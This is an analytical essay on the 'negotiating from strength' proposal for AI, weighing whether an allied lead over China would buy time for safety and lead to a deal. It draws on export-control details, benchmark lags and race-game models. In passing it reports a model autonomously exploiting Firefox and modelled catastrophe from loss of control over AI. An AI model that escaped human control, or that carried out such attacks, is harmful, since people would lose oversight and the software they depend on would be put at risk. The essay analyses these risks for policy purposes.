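# Negotiating from strength on AI: would an allied lead bring China into a later agreement?

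## The proposal and what a lead in AI means

Negotiating from strength on AI is a proposal for the United States and its allies to work together to get well ahead of China in the most advanced artificial intelligence. They would use some of the time gained to make the technology safe, then offer China terms for an agreement while they were still ahead. Critics think the lead would make China less likely to agree, because a country that watches the gap widen has less reason to accept the other side's terms.

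Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects while the United States holds a large advantage, and it sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers, so the measures it asks for would also help its business. Stronger versions of the proposal call for an allied project, in which the United States and its allies would develop the most advanced AI jointly or in close coordination, without China.

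American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading models. The allies would contribute to the coalition mostly through the chip industry, where firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make parts and machines that nobody in China can yet match. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, which makes GLM; DeepSeek; and the internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

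The proposal is a response to the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. If it is coming soon, who develops it first, and by how much, might matter far more than leads in other technologies have.

Much of the argument depends on compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the processing they supply, that companies use to train and run AI. The United States tries to limit China's access to compute through export controls, government limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chipmaking tools to foreign buyers. Washington has widened these controls since October 2022, though not steadily, and in January 2026 it loosened one of them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes how officials stopped presuming they would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, including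 Nvidia's H200, and began judging applications case by case.

Distillation is a way around a shortage of chips. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs do this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. American security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry defended the practice as standard in the industry. Because distillation depends on a stronger model, it can bring a follower close behind the leader, but it is hard to see how it alone could take the follower past.

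### Four things called a lead

In the proposal, a "lead" mostly means how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in the months the other side would need to reach the same level. But people also use the word for having more compute, for using AI more widely in the economy and the army, and for the military advantage that might result, and these four can move in different directions.

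A lead in compute and a lead in models can move in opposite directions. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On that forecast, the gap in chip production doubles in a year. Over roughly the same period, the gap between models narrowed, at least in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, puts two recent Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Possible explanations include distillation and smuggled or rented chips. Another is that American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, which leaves less for training new models.

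Anthropic expects compute to be decisive eventually. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI increasingly does the research, so a lead in compute should compound into a lead in models. That may be right. The narrowing in AISI's tests shows only that the compounding had not yet shown up in that field by mid-2026.

A country with slightly weaker models could gain more from them if its factories, ministries and armed forces adopted them faster. Anthropic treats this as a real danger, pointing to Beijing's "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy. It also reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months a lead in adoption amounts to.

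Military advantage is the hardest of the four to infer from model scores, because a weapon need not be the best in the world to do damage. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, asked the Chinese model GLM 5.3 to break into recent versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it succeeded against six of them, for about $1,000 each and with no human help. The model worked backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Still, the Firefox result shows that a model some months behind the best can attack software that more than 200 million people use.

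The most extreme kind of lead is what strategists would call a decisive lead, one so large that the other side could neither catch up nor defend itself against its military use. A side two years ahead does not have a decisive lead if its rival can still protect its own nuclear forces and power grid. Even a side that could disable those tomorrow has only a brief opportunity if it would lose that ability within weeks. None of the measurements below shows whether a lead is decisive.

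### Where the gap stood in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, people use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States.

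Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag in days does not measure the gap in ability. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better Chinese open-weight model came out. When Kimi first went on sale in October, only one closed model beat it on a related index, by 58 points to 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which by December stood at 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337. That release widened the gap in ability but did not affect the lag in days.

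The measured lag also depends on the test. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, again GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. An earlier comparison over 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or not, so the lag on private tests is probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work. If the same bias is still present, the three-month figure is too low.

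Unreleased models make all of these numbers less certain. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so a chart of public models would omit it. Competitors also cannot distill a model that a company holds back. Chinese labs hold models back too. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights, and Anthropic thinks that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. Either government could therefore claim that its side is further along than its public models suggest. This seems more likely to be true of the American labs, which have more compute to train models they do not sell, but public evidence is not enough to determine how much further along they are.

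The gap in compute is far wider. ChinaTechNews gives an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report a similar ratio from Epoch AI's data on chip imports, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that new capacity is doubling every nine months worldwide. Growing sevenfold takes a little under three doublings, so if both countries' stocks grew at that rate, China would have about as much compute now as the United States had two years ago. By comparison, the gap in models is perhaps three to seven months.

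Part of that contrast comes from counting chips by location. Chinese developers have had more compute than the chips officially in China would supply. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Other chips reach China unrecorded. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia.

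### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Renting chips was legal because export law covered their sale but not their remote use. Since 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, a requirement that American officials reaffirmed in May 2026. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre that had bought them lawfully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

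The rule still regulates the chips themselves. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. One Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, rates at just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, far fewer than at the sites where companies train leading models. The rule adds up data centres that are networked to run as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. It also applies if an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese one.

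The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-based companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. December's figures could not have shown any effect on the gap. The size of the effect will depend on how many licences officials grant and how hard they look for violations.

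### What a month is worth

A lead measured in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is progressing. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates that speed for one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it released the following month after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. Anthropic heavily redacted the report, but the public version includes METR's main conclusion that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

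If that doubling in the pace of progress holds, a side that is six months ahead has made as much progress in that time as used to take a year. Its lead in ability is therefore twice as large as a six-month lead used to be.

METR's estimate is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. At those speeds, the six months would be worth about eight months or eighteen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's result as 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which would make the six months worth a little over eight. Work without clear right answers may be speeding up less.

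The time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current position depends on the follower's own speed. It needs six months if it has sped up as much as the leader, but twelve if it still moves at the old pace, and during those twelve months the leader pulls further ahead. Published figures like Raschka's measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so they would be six months in both cases. They match the lead as defined above only when the two sides move at the same speed.

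The same arithmetic applies to the past two years. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Raschka's count put it 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best open-weight model, was 64 days behind at its release. If the leaders now move twice as fast, 64 days hold as much progress as 128 days did then, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was almost exactly as far behind in ability as R1 had been. If they move only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, the gap in ability shrank by about a third. Either way, Chinese developers must have sped up a good deal to stay this close, whether through their own research or by learning from American models.

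## The argument for building a lead first and offering a deal later

Advocates of building a lead first disagree about how far ahead the coalition has to be and what it should then offer China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the boldest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead on superintelligence and offer China a deal once they are clearly going to win. A month later, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the allies use their hold on the chip industry to trade the benefits of AI for restraint.

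In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would keep growing until its rivals were better off joining than competing. He returned to the idea in two essays in 2026, and Anthropic's *2028* paper came out between them.

### Why the deal would come late

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He argues that AI systems doing research day and night might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years in AI would create a military gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. He doubts that even nuclear weapons would protect the losing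 side, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

With that much at stake, he considers an early treaty unrealistic because "breakout" would be too easy. Breakout means abandoning an agreement, openly or in secret, and reaching the forbidden capability before anyone can respond. If a few months could decide the outcome, each government would be tempted to try it and would fear that the other was about to. He thinks greater concern about AI would not help much, because a government that took AI seriously enough to want a treaty would also understand how much it could win by cheating.

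He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by rushing to build more. When arsenals are very small, or the technology is changing fast, a secret programme can overturn the balance.

A large lead could provide a similar margin of safety, which is probably the best argument for making the deal late. Suppose a government could cheat for six months before anyone noticed, and would gain six months on a rival that kept its word. If China cheated after starting two months behind, it would end up four months ahead. If it started 24 months behind, it would still be 18 months behind, and the coalition would have time to react. But the margin protects only the coalition. If the coalition cheated, China would fall from 24 months behind to 30 and could do little about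 it.

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion more directly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing something as valuable as AI, since there is no meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop.

Until there is a deal, the lead also provides time for safety work. Aschenbrenner would "cash in" part of it, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical point, or by moving much of the compute to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. With a lead of only two months, he expects the United States would race ahead without stopping. Amodei likewise describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments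 hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

A coalition cannot use the same months of its lead for both safety and bargaining power. If it is 24 months ahead and pauses for six, its lead will be 18 months when it negotiates with China, unless China has slowed down too.

### What the coalition would offer

Under Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, the coalition would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, meaning rules to stop the technology from spreading. He takes the nuclear nonproliferation regime as his precedent.

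Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it would know that it could not win. He also wants the deal to protect the coalition, since a country about to lose might attack the winner's data centres while it still could. The offer would therefore have to come after Beijing had given up on winning but before it had decided to attack. He does not estimate how long that interval would last.

Amodei's entente would be a coalition that other countries could join over time. Mateusz's critique of AI racing, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the central passage from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI, offered to more and more countries in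 return for their support in promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the bargain and agreeing to "give up competing with democracies".

Aschenbrenner promises to leave China's political system alone, whereas Amodei's coalition exists partly to spread democracy. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes Amodei's plan and thinks China would first receive civilian benefits in exchange for ending its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours. He expects that AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and that better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr goes further than the passages he quotes, but Chinese officials could easily read the plan the same way. If the Communist Party expected the deal to end its rule, it would have little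 reason to sign, even in return for better medicine and economic growth.

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei puts much less weight on bargaining. He still wants to build a democratic coalition and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres. But he describes himself as sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He writes of containing autocracies and makes them no offer. He even recommends using AI to help democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside, which is hard to reconcile with any promise of non-interference.

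By June 2026 the argument again included an incentive to join. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that coalition members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another, and spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves. The coalition would steadily increase the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less natural partners could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. China could presumably join too, but only if it gave up kinds of surveillance its government already practises. The coalition would try to contain and outcompete any government that remained committed to repression.

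Anthropic's paper is vaguer about the terms of a deal. It describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a finish line, so there is no point at which China has lost and the coalition makes its offer. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead gives Washington leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic does not say what Beijing would get in return. It supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts whenever possible, but considers a lead essential for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has likewise claimed that the American lead made talks with China possible.

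O'Keefe is more specific, and his bargain also binds the leaders. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. These benefits, which would compensate countries for accepting limits, might include subsidised access to models, dedicated compute or cash. Members would also keep non-members from undercutting the rules, chiefly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software. O'Keefe warns against sharing carelessly, because a country that had received chips and model weights could leave and keep them.

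He leaves open whether only democracies should belong. He writes that if China built its own chip industry, the arrangement would become much weaker unless its members let China in. This suggests bargaining with China fairly early, while it still needs what the allies can withhold. Aschenbrenner's reasoning suggests bargaining later, since his coalition waits until China has no hope of winning.

### Where the lead would come from, and what allies add

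The advocates also disagree about what would keep China behind. In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not expect a shortage of advanced chips to be enough. He thought China could make do with an older generation of chips that cost two to three times as much for the same performance, and could build power plants faster than the United States. He expected the lead to come mainly from better algorithms, which might help as much as a data centre ten or even a hundred times larger. China could erase that advantage by stealing the algorithms, so he wanted the labs to tighten their security at once.

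Amodei thinks chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck, and that refusing to sell them to China may be the most important step democracies can take. The record so far partly supports his view, since China is far behind in compute but only months behind in models.

If chips are the bottleneck, the United States needs its allies' help to keep the lead. O'Keefe calculates that the United States and democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML can build the lithography machines needed to make them. American controls would lose much of their effect if an ally sold China what Washington refused to sell.

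Allies could also make the project more legitimate, meaning that other countries would be more willing to accept its authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint public-private partnership to train the most advanced models, and argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or a single state. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* concludes that a coalition of democracies would be more feasible than a United Nations project and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. But it would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

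A coalition would have more to offer than the United States alone. Its members could open their markets and, as Amodei suggests, harmonise their approval of new drugs so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner. Forethought points to Intelsat, the international organisation the United States helped set up to run communications satellites, which brought major benefits to both the United States and its allies compared with America acting alone. Forethought also recommends giving countries outside an AI coalition major benefits and credible reassurance, because the first project to build AI as capable as people might otherwise become something close to a world government.

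Some reasons for a coalition have little to do with bargaining. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) want the United States and its partners to prepare for what the most dangerous people might do with the most advanced models. This preparation would be useful even if China never negotiated.

By late 2026 the coalition existed only in part. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May and found that most of those about technology were holding up, but the political programme had fared badly. The leading labs had not merged, Washington had loosened export controls, and no coordinated democratic coalition had formed. Diplomacy had made some progress. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January.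 Qatar is a monarchy, so the partners already include a country that is not a democracy, and joining a diplomatic framework commits a country to much less than an allied project would.

### Six premises

Mateusz complains that advocates of racing mostly stop at the advice to get ahead and say little about how they would use the lead. He makes an exception for Amodei, and Aschenbrenner's deal is another attempt at an answer. Even so, both leave several steps implicit. For a lead to make AI safer and then end in an agreement with China, six things have to be true:

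1. The coalition can open a large lead over China and hold it.
2. It will spend the lead on safety.
3. China will see that it cannot win.
4. China will then prefer the coalition's terms to resistance.
5. The period before that passes without an attack.
6. The coalition will still offer fair terms, and will keep them.

Aschenbrenner's version needs all six, most of them in a strong form. The lead has to be decisive, or China might reasonably keep trying to catch up. It also has to become visible to Beijing without provoking preventive action, meaning sabotage or force that a country uses now because it expects the balance of power to be worse later. Aschenbrenner thinks the incentives to strike first would be tremendous. Once the coalition had won, nobody could force it to honour its promises, so the deal would depend on its willingness to keep them.

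The entente Amodei proposed in October 2024 also depends on China concluding that it cannot win, although he allows that the coalition's advantage might be temporary. The premise that China will prefer terms is harder to meet here, because the terms threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Amodei's later essays add the safety premise. Under the June version, if China refused, the coalition would carry on without it, but there would be no agreement with the country that matters most.

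Anthropic's argument can hold with weaker forms of the third and fourth premises. China need not admit defeat if it finds cooperation on a particular issue worthwhile. But the argument does depend on Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months, which is much longer than the gap between the two sides' models in late 2026. It also depends on peace in the meantime, and Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Fair terms matter much more once either side is asked to give something up than while the two are only talking.

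*Chips for Peace* requires little of China while China remains outside, because other countries can join without it. The plan relies mainly on the allies' control of advanced chips for its lead, and it makes safety a condition of membership rather than trusting whoever leads to act well. To join, China would have to prefer the terms to staying outside and trust the other members to keep them. It would not have to believe that it had lost, since it could want better chips now while still hoping to build its own.

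The full plan is fragile because it needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six were true would be only about a quarter. The safety benefit depends on fewer of them. A coalition that gained a lead, used it well and avoided a war would have more time to make AI safe even if China never signed anything. Amodei makes roughly this case in his January 2026 essay.

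## Whether a lead buys time for safety

A coalition can use part of its lead for safety only if the lead is long enough. Situational Awareness describes a six-month delay for safety work in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A coalition with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead after that delay, but a coalition with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. With a gap of three to seven months, as in late 2026, the delay would use up most of the lead or put China in front.

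This subtraction assumes that China's pace does not depend on what the coalition does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that can pick up progress from the leader, which is called diffusion. A follower that relies little on diffusion closes the gap faster. If Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distilling American models, a pause in American releases would slow them too, and a six-month delay would shorten the lead by less than six months.

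### How much safety the time would buy

Nobody has measured how much safer six more months of research would make superintelligence. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to show what the answer depends on. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, mainly through loss of control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

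In the model, safety researchers learn at a steady rate, and a year of their work removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. Gan chose the rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Putting other pause lengths into the same equations gives a chance of about 69% for two months, 57% for six and 18% for 24. So even if a coalition could pause for six months, catastrophe would be more likely than not.

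Gan assumed the benefit of pausing by choosing a learning rate for safety researchers that produces it. If they learned nothing during a pause, the delay would only add months of exposure to the models already in use.

Shifting compute from capability research to safety uses up less of a lead than stopping does. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its compute going to capability research finishes in about 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing and extra chips bring diminishing returns. But shifting compute also reduces risk by less than stopping does. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 25% and kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

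Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all the labs, chosen for their joint benefit. Under that rule, the labs would take 69 months to get through the takeoff period, and the risk would fall to about 4%. A two-year lead would be too short for the coalition to move at that pace and still finish first. If China entered the takeoff period 24 months after the coalition and raced through it in 18, it would finish in month 42, 27 months before the coalition.

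### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety as a game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

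A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable one always wins. Its safety depends on Δ, the gap in capability between it and the second team:

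*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader is the better choice only when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

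Applying the formula to a lead in months requires an estimate of how much time a team would save by dropping every precaution. Going from complete safety to none raises a team's score by one point, so Δ is the lead divided by the time saved. The table gives the chance of disaster for illustrative savings of 12 and 30 months.

| Lead | Saving 12 months, *e* = 1 | Saving 12 months, *e* = 0.5 | Saving 30 months, *e* = 1 | Saving 30 months, *e* = 0.5 |
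|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 83% | 67% | 93% | 87% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

This supports Aschenbrenner, because a 24-month lead is much safer than a two-month lead whichever column is closest to the truth. It also suggests that no fixed number of months is enough, since a lead that leaves time for precautions requiring a short delay may not leave time for those requiring a long one.

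The leader's safety depends as much on the enmity between the two sides as on the size of the lead, so a policy that doubles both the coalition's lead and the enmity leaves its safety unchanged. Chip controls plausibly increase both to some degree. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done to change how much capability matters in the race, so they focus on reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreed aims.

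The teams also have to know about the gap. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses its safety level on that basis. With two teams at full enmity, a leader with a capability of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5 whether its rival was close or far behind. The United States and China are somewhere between knowing the gap and knowing only their own capability, since each can test the other's public models but not the ones it withholds.

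Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. At full enmity, it is most dangerous when everyone knows every team's capability. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute this to the extreme assumption that the slightest edge in score guarantees victory. When they let luck affect who wins, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. This supports the case for a large lead, provided China can see it.

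### Ding's objection, and the danger from the side that is behind

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper as unfounded in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter. One is that neck-and-neck competition discourages responsible AI. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He quotes a passage from *Racing to the Precipice* in which Armstrong and colleagues explain that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability is low, but less dangerous when it is higher.

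The passage concerns the number of teams, not the gap between them, so it does not bear on Anthropic's claim. It applies only when each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and each extra team raises the odds that a strong one is in the race and wins it. A larger field also tends to put the second team closer to the first, so risk and the gap can fall together. But the narrower gap does not cause the fall in risk, because none of the teams knows about it. The result that does deal with the gap, Δ/*e*, supports Anthropic's claim.

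A later model better supports Ding's doubt. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster, so it does not matter how recklessly the others behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), either of two states can deploy a technology before it is safe. A state far behind gives up, because cutting corners would not be enough to win. A state that is only somewhat behind, and badly wants to stop its rival, cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. Under high enmity, the shared danger then falls if the trailing state catches up.

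If that is right, moving from parity to a lead of a few months could reduce safety, and only a much larger lead would improve it. Where the harmful range begins and ends is unknown, but a lead of three to seven months could easily fall within it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that being behind could make a country less careful. Participants played a race in which they could advance safely or unsafely, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game are a weak guide to what the Chinese government would do, but an advocate of a large lead still has to weigh any precautions China drops against those the coalition adds.

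### Whether the leader would slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leader uses its whole advantage for safety, because it gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin. A real leader might want to do both, and so might use less of its advantage for safety.

A frontrunner might slow down out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. Racing lowers a player's safety from 1 to 0.85 and improves its odds against a rival that pauses. If the paper's measure of that boost is set at 1, racing raises an even chance of winning to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%, so a frontrunner that is nearly certain to win gains very little from taking on the extra danger.

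The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a less encouraging example. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations made this look very unlikely, but Edward Teller and others kept worrying until the first test. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason the project went ahead. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

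President Trump faced a version of the choice in September 2026. Amodei had just called for slower development. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. His proposal matches Aschenbrenner's description of cashing in almost exactly. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower.

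When reporters put the question to Trump the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there could be "guardrails" but gave no details. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures, so long as the country did not lose its edge. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted quick action to slow development, so a different government might choose differently.

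Trump's answer does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects a country with a lead of only a few months to race. But the reason Trump gave is worrying. "Whoever wins AI wins" is an argument for keeping a lead of any size, and he did not mention a point at which he would start to use it for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. A 24-month lead would make falling behind less likely, but it would also give officials more to lose.

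### Rivals inside the coalition

The leading companies, as well as the president, would have to agree to slow down. The gap in *Racing to the Precipice* is between the first team and the second, whoever they are. If both are American companies, China's distance behind them does not enter the formula. A coalition could therefore be two years ahead of China while its leading companies are a few weeks apart, each with no more room to slow down than before.

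Gan's 18-month race is of this kind, with three companies competing for a commercial prize. A company that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company adopts the careful pace alone, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less safety benefit than it would from a rule that applied to all three.

Secrecy makes voluntary restraint even harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can keep new capabilities internal for a time before deploying them. The longer that delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding that both will go slowly.

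The United States has not set the common rule. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and audits. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits might still reduce the danger by getting companies to work harder on safety, but each company would gain as much from going faster as it did before.

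An allied project could solve this by merging the leading companies or putting them under one authority. A single decision-maker would then control the lead and could choose to use it for safety work. The safety argument for a lead therefore depends a good deal on the coalition's internal organisation, which hardly existed in late 2026.

### Leaks

A coalition that pauses has to protect what it has already built. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If China were also less cautious, it could then overtake the United States. Such a theft would cut a 24-month lead to almost nothing, and a coalition that didn't notice might continue a six-month pause that was now longer than its lead.

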